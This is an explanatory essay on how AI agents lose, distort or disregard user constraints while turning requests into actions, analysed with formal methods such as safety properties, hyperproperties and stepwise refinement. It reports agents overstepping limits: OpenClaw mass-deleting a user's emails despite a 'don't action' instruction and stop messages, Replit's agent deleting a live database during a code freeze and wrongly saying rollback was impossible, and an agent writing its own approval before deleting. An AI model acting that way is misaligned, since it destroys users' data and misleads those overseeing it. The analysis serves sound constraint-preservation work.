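# Preserving constraints as AI agents turn a request into actions

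## The steps between a request and an action

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a person, such as sorting mail, editing files, running code or making bookings. The person describes the task in ordinary language, usually giving a goal and some limits on how to achieve it, called constraints. The agent turns this request into actions on a real mailbox or database through several steps, each producing a more detailed version of the request. A constraint can be lost or change meaning at any step.

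Computer scientists faced the same difficulty earlier with programs, which also begin as a statement of what somebody wants and end as machine instructions. Three bodies of theory address what is preserved in that process. Stepwise refinement adds detail to a description without permitting anything the description ruled out. Compiler correctness aims to prove that a translator keeps the meaning of the programs it translates, while translation validation checks each translation separately instead of assuming the translator is correct.

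### Two incidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman also reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, though the agent's message afterwards put the loss at hundreds of emails.

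The other case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change any code without permission. During what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze", the agent deleted the live database, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked and he recovered the data. A day later he tried again to freeze the code, failed, and concluded that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools.

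### From words to execution

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the term this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are operations that other software offers to it, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a message. A tool call is structured text that names one of these operations and supplies its arguments. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application around the model reads the call, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either produces another tool call or stops. A deletion therefore always exists as a request before it happens, and ordinary code could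 inspect the request at that point, though nothing in the loop requires it to.

On each round, the model works from the text it receives, which has a maximum length called the context window, measured in tokens (short fragments of words). A large inbox fills it. Many agents then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and continue from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". An instruction to wait for approval is this kind of context, because it doesn't matter while the agent is reading and sorting messages but becomes decisive once the agent is ready to delete them.

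The example throughout is this request: "Clear out my inbox. Suggest what to delete, delete nothing until I say so, and let nothing from my medical messages reach anyone else." It can take five forms as an agent turns it into actions on the mailbox.

| Form | What it is | Who or what produces it | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The request in ordinary language | The user | "delete nothing until I say so" |
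| Specification | A statement of required behaviour that a machine can check | A person or a language model; often nobody | No deletion of a message without an earlier approval of that message |
| Plan | An ordered list of steps | The language model | List the messages, suggest deletions, wait, delete the approved ones |
| Code or tool calls | A script, or structured requests to tools | The language model | A call to the delete tool with one message's identifier |
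| Execution | Changes in the world | The application, the operating system, the mail server | The message leaves the inbox |

The second row is usually empty. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026) observe in *RefineAct* that when a user writes "clean up my disk", the agent interprets, plans and acts without any explicit statement of what cleaning up means or which actions are out of bounds. The plan itself may be only a few lines of text in the context, which the model revises after every result. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent has no single program to examine. Its behaviour depends on prompts, tools, memories and plans, some of which the agent writes while it runs. Unlike a compiler, which translates a finished text, an agent goes back and forth between planning and acting, perhaps hundreds of times for a big inbox, and it has to preserve the approval rule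 through every round.

The last row involves no language model, but errors can still occur there. A shell command (a line of text that the operating system carries out) goes through five stages of packing and unpacking between the agent and the intended program, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command containing console.log("test") that arrives as console.log(test) because one stage removed the quotation marks. The researchers examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows machines during normal work. The shell tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. These rates are for the kinds of call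 most exposed to alteration. A simple request to delete message 4127 would probably arrive intact, but a deletion command built around a quoted search pattern may lose its quotation marks and match messages that nobody approved for deletion.

The same study shows that the usual log of calls and results can mislead about which step failed. From that log, 95.1% of the production failures looked like the language model's fault, but the path from call to program had caused more than half of them.

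### Intent as a goal and constraints

To say that a constraint survived, one needs a definition of what survives. Batole and colleagues, whose system checks an agent's actions before they run, define an intent as a pair I = (G, C). G is a goal, a condition on the state of the world when the task ends. C is a set of constraints, conditions that must hold throughout. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, which takes the world from a starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ. The plan is correct if

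G(sₙ) is true, and c(sᵢ) is true for every constraint c in C and every state sᵢ along the way.

Unlike the goal, which only has to be met in the final state, the constraints must hold in every state along the way. Replit's rollback was welcome because it restored the database, but it did not undo the violation, since the database had already passed through a state that Lemkin had forbidden.

For the inbox request the parts are these:

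- **Goal:** the user has a list of suggested deletions, and every message they approved for deletion is gone.
- **Approval constraint:** at every moment, each message the agent has deleted is one whose deletion the user had already approved.
- **Secrecy constraint:** at every moment, nothing from the medical messages has reached anyone but the user.

An agent that does nothing keeps both constraints but fails the goal, so the goal and the constraints are both needed. The approval constraint also shows that "state" must include a record of approvals as well as the contents of the mailbox, because two mailboxes missing the same forty messages look identical whether or not the user approved the deletions. Secrecy fits the definition even less well. A snapshot may show that the agent forwarded no medical message, but not what a recipient could infer from a message the agent did send.

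Batole and colleagues define a plan's correctness relative to the output of F, the procedure that turns the user's sentence into the pair (G, C). If F leaves out the approval rule, a plan that deletes four hundred messages at once can still be correct under this definition. No later check in the chain would reveal the mistake, because each one compares the agent's behaviour with a pair that already lacks the rule.

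### Lost, distorted, disregarded

A constraint is lost when a later step no longer contains it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to notice. They study side constraints, which are instructions whose removal leaves the main task intact and changes only which behaviour is acceptable. An agent that has lost one carries on competently, with a clear objective and a tidy summary of its progress. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares two runs with the same model, task, tools and moment of compaction, which differ only in how the constraint is represented. In both, the operator asks an agent to inspect a failed software deployment and prepare a plan for reversing it, but not to carry out the reversal on the live system. The first two turns are identical, and the runs diverge at the third, after the preliminary check has failed and the forbidden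 tool has become available.

The remedy for losing a constraint is to carry it forward, preferably word for word and outside whatever the agent summarises. OpenClaw has since moved partly towards this. Its documentation page *Compaction* describes a summariser that, when the history is too long to read whole, reserves a quarter of the text it can read for the user's older messages, because these contain the requests, decisions and corrections. This makes a constraint more likely to survive, but the summariser may still leave it out of the summary. The same page says that older details and pending requests may in some cases still leave the model's context.

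A distorted constraint remains in place, but its meaning has changed. "Delete nothing until I say so" turns into "confirm before deleting anything important", or the user's approval of one batch is treated as approval of the whole job. "Medical messages" is narrowed to messages from the doctor's address, which leaves out the pharmacy and the insurer. Some distortions are misreadings. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has a category for agents that misread the user's goal or constraints and so produce the wrong sequence of steps. Others begin with an ambiguous request. For example, the language model often runs on another company's servers, and the words "anyone else" do not make clear whether that company counts. Repeating a distorted rule at every step only preserves the distortion. Comparing the later version with the earlier one helps, but at least one of them has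 to be exact enough to compare against. Yang and colleagues could detect altered commands because a shell command, unlike an English sentence, has a definite meaning that they could recover with the receiving program's own parser.

An agent disregards a constraint when the constraint is present and the agent understands it but acts against it anyway. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent failures that involve no attacker, includes everyday cases that look like this: a user sets a hotel budget below 800 yuan and the agent books a room for 1,200, or a user says not to contact a client directly and the agent sends the client a confirmation. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, calls one variety "half-acknowledgment", in which the agent identifies the constraint and then reasons its way past it. This happened in three of the 25 cases that the study analyzes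 in detail. Neither better memory nor better translation would have changed those outcomes. Batole and colleagues distinguish understanding a constraint from being bound by it, because text in a prompt only shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next. The remedy has to be a component outside the model that can refuse to run the call. Part of Replit's response was of this kind. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whether or not the agent respects a freeze.

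The three failures can look identical from outside. In another *HINTBench* example, a user asks for a draft of a rejection email and the agent sends the email. The agent may have taken "draft" to include sending, or it may have understood the request and sent the email anyway. The line between a lost constraint and a disregarded one is also not always sharp, because a rule can stay in the context and gradually stop having any effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes this for rules about what not to do.

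Yue's case is usually described as a clear instance of a lost constraint. She concluded that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. That is the most likely explanation, but some of the evidence fits it poorly. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply is weak evidence, because her question had just restated the rule and a language model will readily produce a fitting apology. Her stop messages are harder to reconcile with the explanation, because she sent them during the deletions, and a compaction that had already happened cannot have removed them. Either they didn't reach the model in time or they reached it and had no effect, and the published screenshots don't show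 which. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out.

The Replit deletion looks more like disregard, and Batole and colleagues read it that way. The main evidence is again the agent's own confession that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions, but the same agent also wrongly declared the data unrecoverable. Without a record of its context when it issued the command, we can't rule out that the instructions had been lost in this case too.

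A remedy does little if it is chosen for the wrong failure. In an inbox experiment that Wang and colleagues built on Yue's case, restating the rule after compaction reduced unapproved deletions but did not eliminate them. A blocking component has the opposite weakness, because it enforces the rule it is given even if that rule has been distorted. It therefore makes sense to take the chain one step at a time and ask what must be true of each step for a constraint that held before it to hold after it.

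In the table, a constraint holds of a specification, plan or script if every run that the document permits satisfies the constraint. It holds of an execution, which is a single run, if that run satisfies it. A step that preserves the constraint in this sense can be repeated as often as the loop requires, but if a step only tends to preserve it, the chance of a violation grows with each repetition. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the errors are independent, such a system has about a 36% chance of completing all 20 steps without an error.

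## Kinds of constraint and what it means to keep one

A plan or a script keeps a constraint if every run it permits keeps it, so an exact definition has to begin with single runs. A trace is the ordered record of the observable events in one run. For the inbox agent, the events might be suggest(m), approve(m), delete(m) and send(m, r), where m is a message and r a recipient. A trace property is a requirement that each trace either meets or fails, and it can be written as the set P of all traces that meet it. If T is the set of traces that a program or agent can produce, the program satisfies the property when

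T ⊆ P.

A single trace outside P shows that the program does not satisfy the property, but traces inside P are much weaker evidence that it does, because a later run may still produce a trace outside P.

The definition covers only events recorded in the trace. Barke and Murali describe an agent with a rule about reading an email and replying to it. The agent can leak a password between those two steps and still satisfy the rule, because the trace has no event for leaks. The approval rule has a similar weakness unless only the user can cause the event approve(m). In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, one agent wrote an approval-like statement itself and then deleted an email. If the log recorded that statement as an approval, it would show no violation.

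### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement in 1977. A safety property rules out something bad, while a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They treat every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that

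αβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

Such a beginning is a bad prefix. "Delete nothing until I say so" is a safety property, because any trace that breaks the rule has a bad prefix ending with its first unapproved deletion. Restoring the message or approving the deletion afterwards does not undo the violation, just as Replit's rollback did not.

P is a liveness property if for every finite sequence α

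αβ ∈ P for at least one continuation β.

"Finish the clean-up" is a liveness property if it means that every message the user approves for deletion eventually leaves the inbox. However long an approved message has sat in the inbox, the agent may still delete it, so no finite log can prove a violation.

A deadline changes this, because "Finish by six" is a safety property if the trace records the time. Once a trace reaches six o'clock with an approved message still in the inbox, no later action can undo the violation. However, the agent may be unable to comply if the user approves two hundred messages at 5:59. "Delete each message within an hour of its approval" is also a safety property and avoids that problem.

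The word "until" can also be ambiguous. Alpern and Schneider use it for a property with two parts: an event of one kind eventually happens, and only events of another kind come before it. A user who says "delete nothing until I say so" means only the second part, the safety part, which forbids deleting anything before approval. Under Alpern and Schneider's reading, the user would also have to give approval eventually, so a run in which the agent waited for an approval that never came would count as a violation.

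Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with all traces outside P̄. The intersection of P̄ and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, every continuation of α lies outside P̄ and is therefore in L.

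A task's goal, treated as a condition on the final state, splits into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is that the agent never stops in a state where the goal fails, and the liveness part is that it eventually stops. An agent that stops for good with forty approved messages still in the inbox has violated the safety part, and the violation can be seen in a log. This split depends on how traces represent stopping, and *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco et al., 2018) cautions that the definition of liveness is highly sensitive to such details.

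### Secrecy compares runs

The constraint "Let nothing from my medical messages reach anyone else" is not a trace property. Suppose a colleague proposes a meeting and the agent replies "Sorry, Thursday doesn't work." The reply mentions nothing medical, but if the agent declined because of a hospital appointment it found in a medical message, information from that message has reached the colleague. Whether information leaked depends on what the agent would have replied if the medical messages had been different, and that reply belongs to another trace.

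*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each member is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Any trace property P can also be expressed as a hyperproperty, namely the set of all subsets of P.

The main example is noninterference, an idea developed by researchers at the institute SRI. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For deterministic systems, Clarkson and Schneider write this as a condition on the whole set T of traces: for every trace t in T, there must be a trace t′ in T that has no secret inputs but the same public events. In the inbox example, everyone except the user would have to see exactly the same events if somebody removed all the medical messages before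 the agent started.

This standard is demanding, because even the absence of an output can reveal a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends an email reading "rich!" only if an account balance exceeds some threshold. The recipient learns about the balance from the email's arrival, and someone who knows how the program works also learns from its absence. In a subtler variant, the secret determines whether the program skips an assignment that would have stopped the email. A tool that marks data as secret only when a statement runs misses this leak, because the assignment did not run.

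Language models add a complication. They sample their output, so two runs on the same mailbox can differ by chance, and a requirement of identical behaviour would fail even without a leak. Garby and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic version. In simplified form, for any two possible contents h and h′ of the medical messages and any outcome o that other people might see,

Pr(o | h) = Pr(o | h′).

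Like most such guarantees, this version allows leaks through whether a run finishes. Such a leak may reveal only one bit per run, but a retry loop outside the protected program can repeat it until the whole secret is exposed.

Two runs of a system can be enough to prove that it violates some forms of secrecy. Observational determinism requires a system to look the same to outsiders whenever it starts from states they cannot tell apart, so two runs that look alike to them at the start and then visibly diverge prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that such a requirement becomes an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. If an agent samples its output, however, two runs can differ by chance, so a tester has to compare many runs with each version of the medical messages.

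A rule about single runs is simpler than secrecy but an imperfect substitute for it. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples forbids a system to write to the network after reading a file. The inbox equivalent, "send nothing after opening a medical message", is a safety property. It would prevent most leaks, although the sudden silence might reveal something. It would also stop the agent from answering any other email. Barke and Murali list a milder rule, which forbids sending anything derived from data with a confidential label. Its value depends on whether the labels follow the information everywhere, including into a decision to decline a meeting. Strict noninterference would also block useful actions, such as confirming an appointment with the clinic that proposed it.

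### Harder cases

If several agents share a limit of €500 and three of them each spend €200, no agent's own trace exceeds the limit, but the combined trace does at the third purchase. The limit is a safety property of the combined trace, so somebody has to keep that trace and put nearly simultaneous purchases in order. Delegation makes this harder. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent holding a resource hands work on it to a sub-agent, and the log may record the release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. The same events can therefore satisfy or violate the rule against acquiring a resource twice, depending on how they are logged. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether money in a shared budget counts as spent when an agent delegates it or when the sub-agent pays.

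"Keep the average cost of a clean-up below one euro" is a hyperproperty if the average is taken over all possible runs, as Clarkson and Schneider show for mean response times. One expensive run does not break the rule if enough cheap ones balance it. An upper limit on the probability of an unapproved deletion also concerns the whole set of runs.

"Ask before anything irreversible" has the same form as the approval rule, but the trace may not show which actions are irreversible. The delete tool in Wang and colleagues' experiment only moved messages to the trash, and Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible when it later worked. Taken literally, an action is irreversible if no possible future undoes it, which depends on traces other than the one being checked. The practical solution is to list the irreversible actions in advance. Barke and Murali's points of no return would be a reasonable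 start: sending an email, submitting an order, disclosing private information and committing a destructive operation. With such a list, the rule is a safety property, but it doesn't cover irreversible actions that the list omits.

Only part of the instruction "Keep the style of the existing code" can be made exact. A program can check indentation and naming, but people disagree about whether a function is in the spirit of the code around it. Barke and Murali discuss the same difficulty with the phrase "busy intersection", whose meaning changes with the hour and the size of the town. The style can also drift over fifty small edits that each look acceptable, so there may be no definite point at which the agent broke the constraint. Once the agent has made some of those edits, they become part of the existing code it is supposed to match, unless the user chooses a reference version at the start.

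"Use common sense" is even harder to express as a trace property. It does not pick out even a rough set of allowed traces, because it is meant to cover situations that nobody thought of when making the request. One could define P as the set of traces that a judge accepts, where the judge is a person or a language model. P is then formally a trace property if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same trace. But a guarantee would concern the judge's verdicts, which may differ from what the user would have wanted. Barke and Murali remark that language models have made such predicates "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust".

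### When a constraint begins and ends

Wang and colleagues treat a side constraint as in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. *Property Specification Scopes*, a catalogue of patterns for formal requirements, distinguishes five scopes: the entire run, the part before some event, the part after it, the part between two events, and "after-until". The last two differ only when the second event never happens. If nobody lifts a code freeze, a freeze scoped "between the freeze and its lifting" forbids nothing, whereas one scoped "after-until" stays in force. A user who announces a freeze almost certainly means "after-until".

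In the inbox request, secrecy applies to the whole run and probably beyond it, since notes the agent saves today could reveal a diagnosis next month. The ban on deleting a message ends when the user approves that deletion, but the user may change their mind. The rule should therefore allow delete(m) only after an approve(m) with no revoke(m) in between.

Whether an agent has violated a constraint can depend on how the trace orders events. Suppose the user revokes approval for deletions at 6:00 and the agent receives the message at 6:01. Deletions made in that minute are violations if the trace orders events by when the user sent the message, but not if it orders them by when the agent received it. With the first ordering, an agent can violate the rule without any chance to comply.

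### Five types of side constraint

Wang and colleagues sort side constraints by what each one restricts. The table gives one of their examples for each type and the formal class that example belongs to when read literally.

| Type | What it restricts | Example | Formal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" | Safety |
| Information | What it may include in outputs or pass to tools | "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form" | Safety for the number itself; a hyperproperty if hints also count |
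| Process | How it reaches an answer or completes a task | "Always do a web search before answering" | Safety |
| Preference | Which of several equally valid options it picks | "When you cite something, use the primary source" | Safety, if the trace shows which sources were available |
| Output | The form of the response | "Reply in bullet points only" | Safety |

The approval rule is an action constraint, and the secrecy rule is an information constraint. "Finish the clean-up" is the goal itself, so it is not in the table. Read literally, nearly all of the study's fifteen examples are safety properties. The main exception tells the agent to run commands without asking for confirmation, which also requires it to run them. The literal reading is most doubtful for information constraints, because users who want something kept private rarely mean only the exact words.

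The guarantees available for a constraint depend on its class. To prove a safety property, one looks for a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event. A component that watches a single run may also be able to block that event. To prove a liveness property, one needs a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of approved messages still in the inbox. Such a quantity is hard to find when a language model chooses each step, because the model may list the inbox again, which leaves the number unchanged. Secrecy requires comparing runs, and adding detail to a design can break it even when every trace property is preserved. Abate and colleagues found that preserving trace properties against hostile code requires protecting a program's internal data from tampering, while preserving hyperproperties also requires hiding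 that data.

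## Stepwise refinement: adding detail without losing correctness

Stepwise refinement adds detail to a specification in small steps, each of which must preserve correctness, until a computer can run the result. For the inbox request, the method would cover the part of the chain from a specification containing the approval rule to the code that deletes messages.

Edsger Dijkstra proposed stepwise refinement as a way of proving programs correct while writing them, and Niklaus Wirth popularized it in a 1971 paper. At first, programmers judged by intuition whether a step was sound. *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980), a revision of Back's 1978 thesis, observes that the steps are often too complicated to judge this way and develops a formal system for proving them sound. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) treats a specification as a program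 that no computer can execute, so a derivation stays in one language throughout.

*On the Notion of Correct Refinement of Programs* (Back, 1980) gives a small example, a program that computes X^Y using only simple arithmetic. The first version sets u to X, v to Y and z to 1, then repeats the instruction "decrease v while keeping u^v · z equal to X^Y" until v is 0. No computer can run that instruction, but the version is already correct, because when v reaches 0 the equation reduces to z = X^Y. The programmer can now replace the instruction with code that subtracts 1 from v and multiplies z by u. A faster replacement halves v and squares u whenever v is even. Both keep the equation true, so the programmer doesn't have to recheck the loop.

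### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra's weakest precondition gives "correct" a precise meaning. For a program S and a condition R on the final state (a postcondition), the weakest precondition wp(S, R) holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. If S adds 1 to x and R is x > 5, then wp(S, R) is x > 4. If S can take either of two branches, both must finish with R true.

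A program S′ refines S, in symbols S ⊑ S′, when for every postcondition R

wp(S, R) ⇒ wp(S′, R).

S′ guarantees every result that S guarantees from the same starting state. It may also work from more starting states or allow fewer outcomes. In an example from Morgan and colleagues, S halves x if 2 divides it and divides x by 3 if 3 divides it. When x is 6, S may do either, and when x is 7, it may fail. S′ halves x if it is even and otherwise divides it by 3, rounding down. It always finishes, and it always turns 6 into 3. S′ is therefore an acceptable replacement for S, even though the two programs behave differently.

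Back derives refinement from a more general idea: P′ refines P if P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. What counts as refinement then depends on what a specification can express. Suppose specifications require only that the result be correct if the program finishes. An endless loop then refines every program, because it never produces a wrong result. The definition with wp excludes this by requiring the program to finish. But it covers only the program's initial and final states, so a refinement can still violate a constraint that must hold throughout a task.

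### The specification statement and its laws

Morgan's specification statement has the form

w : [pre, post].

It means: if pre holds at the start, finish in a state where post holds, and change no variables except those in w. The list w is the frame. As long as post does not refer to the variables' starting values, the statement's weakest precondition is

wp(w : [pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ R).

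The frame affects a statement's meaning. The statement x : [true, x = y] is equivalent to the assignment x := y. If the frame includes y as well, a program can also satisfy the statement by setting y to x, or by setting both to some third value.

When the precondition is false, a specification statement permits any behaviour. For example, if the specification for a test inbox has the precondition "at most 1,000 messages", a program that meets the specification may do anything to a larger inbox, including emptying it.

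The calculus consists of laws for replacing one statement with another. The table gives five of them, again for the simple case in which post does not refer to starting values.

| Law | Refinement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post |
| Split into a sequence | w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, mid] ; w : [mid, post] | None; mid can be any condition |
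| Shrink the frame | w, x : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post] | None |
| Introduce an assignment | w, x : [pre, post] ⊑ x := e | pre ⇒ post, with e in place of x |

The conditions in the last column are proof obligations. They are statements of ordinary logic, so a theorem prover can often check them without human help. Choosing which laws to apply is the creative part. The Cambridge lecture slides *Local Reasoning and Separation Logic* note that one series of laws leads from the specification of a sorted array to bubble sort and another to insertion sort.

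Long derivations depend on two further facts. Refinement is transitive: if S ⊑ S′ and S′ ⊑ S″, then S ⊑ S″, because the implications between weakest preconditions chain together. It is also monotonic, meaning that if Q refines P, then replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines the larger program. For a sequence P ; C the proof takes one line:

wp(P ; C, R) = wp(P, wp(C, R)) ⇒ wp(Q, wp(C, R)) = wp(Q ; C, R).

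In a derivation of fifty steps, each step usually changes one fragment of the program. Monotonicity ensures that refining the fragment refines the whole program, so the programmer doesn't have to recheck the whole program after every change. Because refinement is also transitive, the code produced by the fifty steps refines the original specification.

Some languages have constructs that are not monotonic. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock give the example of private attributes in object-oriented languages, since an improved class may lack a private attribute that the surrounding code uses. An agent's loop is probably a worse case, because the text of each step becomes part of the context from which the model chooses the next, so replacing a step with a better one may change everything that follows.

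### Deriving the inbox task

Let M be the set of messages in the inbox at the start, and let cand(M) be the ones that a fixed rule selects for deletion, such as newsletters more than a year old. A first attempt at the specification is

proposed, approved, inbox : [inbox = M, proposed = cand(M) ∧ approved ⊆ proposed ∧ inbox = M ∖ approved].

The program has to finish with the right list of proposals, a set of approved messages drawn from that list, and an inbox that lacks exactly the approved messages. Two conditions serve as halfway points:

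- **A:** inbox = M ∧ proposed = cand(M)
- **B:** A ∧ approved ⊆ proposed

Applying the sequence law twice and shrinking each frame gives three statements, where post is the postcondition above.

| Step | Statement | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Build proposals | proposed : [inbox = M, A] | proposed := cand(inbox) |
| Obtain approval | approved : [A, B] | Still open |
| Delete what the user approved | inbox : [B, post] | inbox := inbox ∖ approved |

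The assignment law justifies the code in the first and last rows. In the last row, B guarantees that the inbox still equals M, so removing the approved messages leaves M ∖ approved, as post requires.

The middle statement should become code that asks the user. But the assignment

approved := proposed

also refines it. The proof obligation is that A implies A ∧ proposed ⊆ proposed, which is trivially true. The finished program draws up a list, approves the whole list itself and deletes everything on it. Every step of its derivation is valid, because the proof treats "approved" as a variable like any other, and the frame allows the program to write to it. The agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment that wrote its own approval-like statement did much the same.

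Taking "approved" out of the frame does not solve the problem, because the variable would then keep the value it had before the program made any proposals. If it started empty, the program could never delete anything. If it contained a message outside cand(M), no program could satisfy the postcondition.

A specification of this second kind is infeasible, and Morgan and colleagues call such specifications miracles. The extreme case is [true, false], which has to finish from any state in a state where false holds. Its weakest precondition is true for every R, because false implies anything, so by the definition it refines every program. No computer can run it, since no executable program ever ends in an impossible state. A statement w : [pre, post] is feasible exactly when

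pre ⇒ ∃w. post,

that is, when every permitted starting state has at least one acceptable outcome that the program can reach by changing only w.

Miracles can result from ordinary design mistakes. In one example from Morgan and colleagues, the goal is x = 0 and the programmer decides that the last step will be x := y. The step before it must then make y equal 0 while changing only x. The derivation so far is formally valid but cannot lead to code. *Local Reasoning and Separation Logic* calls such dead ends safe because they never yield an incorrect executable program. That is true when the programmer goes back and tries another design, but an agent facing an impossible subtask can instead drop the requirement that made it impossible, and the result is no longer a refinement.

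The solution for the inbox is to model approval as an input from outside. Let yes(m) be the user's answer when shown message m. The program may read it only through an operation ask(m), which displays the message and waits, and yes appears in no frame. The part of the postcondition about approval becomes

approved = {m ∈ proposed : yes(m)}.

The assignment `approved := proposed` now requires a proof that the user says yes to every proposal. The specification doesn't imply that, so the proof fails. Code that calls `ask` for each proposed message and collects the approved ones satisfies the statement. The proof assumes that `ask` reaches the user and returns their answer. If the agent could answer on the user's behalf, the derivation would still be valid, but this assumption would be false.

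### The states in between

Even the corrected specification permits a program that copies the inbox, deletes every message, asks the user, and then restores the messages they did not approve. Its final state is correct, but it has broken the rule "delete nothing until I say so". The frame doesn't prevent this either, because a program may change a variable outside the frame as long as it restores the original value by the end.

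One repair is to add a variable that logs every deletion and the approvals in force at that moment, and to require in the postcondition that the log contain no unapproved deletion. This works for programs that finish, provided they cannot edit the log. An agent that watches a mailbox indefinitely has no final state to check, and a program that crashes halfway may never reach one.

The more general approach compares traces instead of final states. A detailed system with trace set T′ refines an abstract one with trace set T if T′ ⊆ T, after translating the detailed events into abstract ones. If every trace in T keeps a constraint, then every trace in T′ does too. Action systems, which Back developed with Reino Kurki-Suonio in the 1980s, suit this approach. An action system has a starting state and a set of actions, each with a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the action can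 run. The system repeatedly picks an action whose guard holds. For the inbox, three actions suffice:

- **Propose:** if m is in the inbox and matches the rule, add m to the proposals.
- **Approve:** if m is among the proposals, the user may add m to the approved messages.
- **Delete:** if every message in a set D is approved and still in the inbox, remove D from the inbox.

The guard on the third action prevents unapproved deletions, so no trace of this system contains one. The program that empties the inbox and restores it later is not a refinement, because its first deletion doesn't match any action the system allows.

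To prove that one system refines another, one would rather compare single steps than whole traces. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport studied a way of doing this in 1988. A refinement mapping is a function f from the states of the detailed system to the states of the abstract one, with these properties:

1. f leaves the externally visible part of the state unchanged.
2. f takes every starting state to a starting state.
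3. Whenever the detailed system takes a step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from f(s) to f(s′), or the two are the same state.
4. Whatever the abstract system must eventually do still happens in the detailed one.

The first three properties are enough to preserve safety properties, including the approval rule. The fourth is for liveness. Without it, a system that does nothing would count as a refinement.

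Suppose the mail server deletes in two stages, first marking messages and later purging all marked messages at once. Let f count a message as deleted once the server has purged it. Marking corresponds to no change in the abstract system, and purging corresponds to the delete action with D as the set of marked messages. The third property holds only if the user has approved every marked message. If another mail program has marked an unapproved message, the proof fails at the purge, where the real violation would occur. The result also depends on f. Under this f, moving unapproved messages to a trash folder that the server never purges would not count as deletion, though the user may consider it deletion.

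Abadi and Lamport also showed that a correct implementation sometimes has no refinement mapping until one adds auxiliary variables that record its past or anticipate its future. Failing to find a mapping therefore does not prove that an implementation is wrong.

### Choices the specification leaves open

Cavalcanti and colleagues explain that specifications leave choices open on purpose, so that designers can make them later, when they have more information. The calculus allows any way of settling such a choice, no matter who settles it, so it does not protect constraints that nobody wrote down.

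The inbox specification does not determine how the program computes cand(M). The program could upload every message, including the medical ones, to an outside service that recognises newsletters. It would then propose the right messages, ask for approval and delete only what the user approved. This would break the user's secrecy rule, but the program would still be a correct refinement because the specification has no variable for what other people have received.

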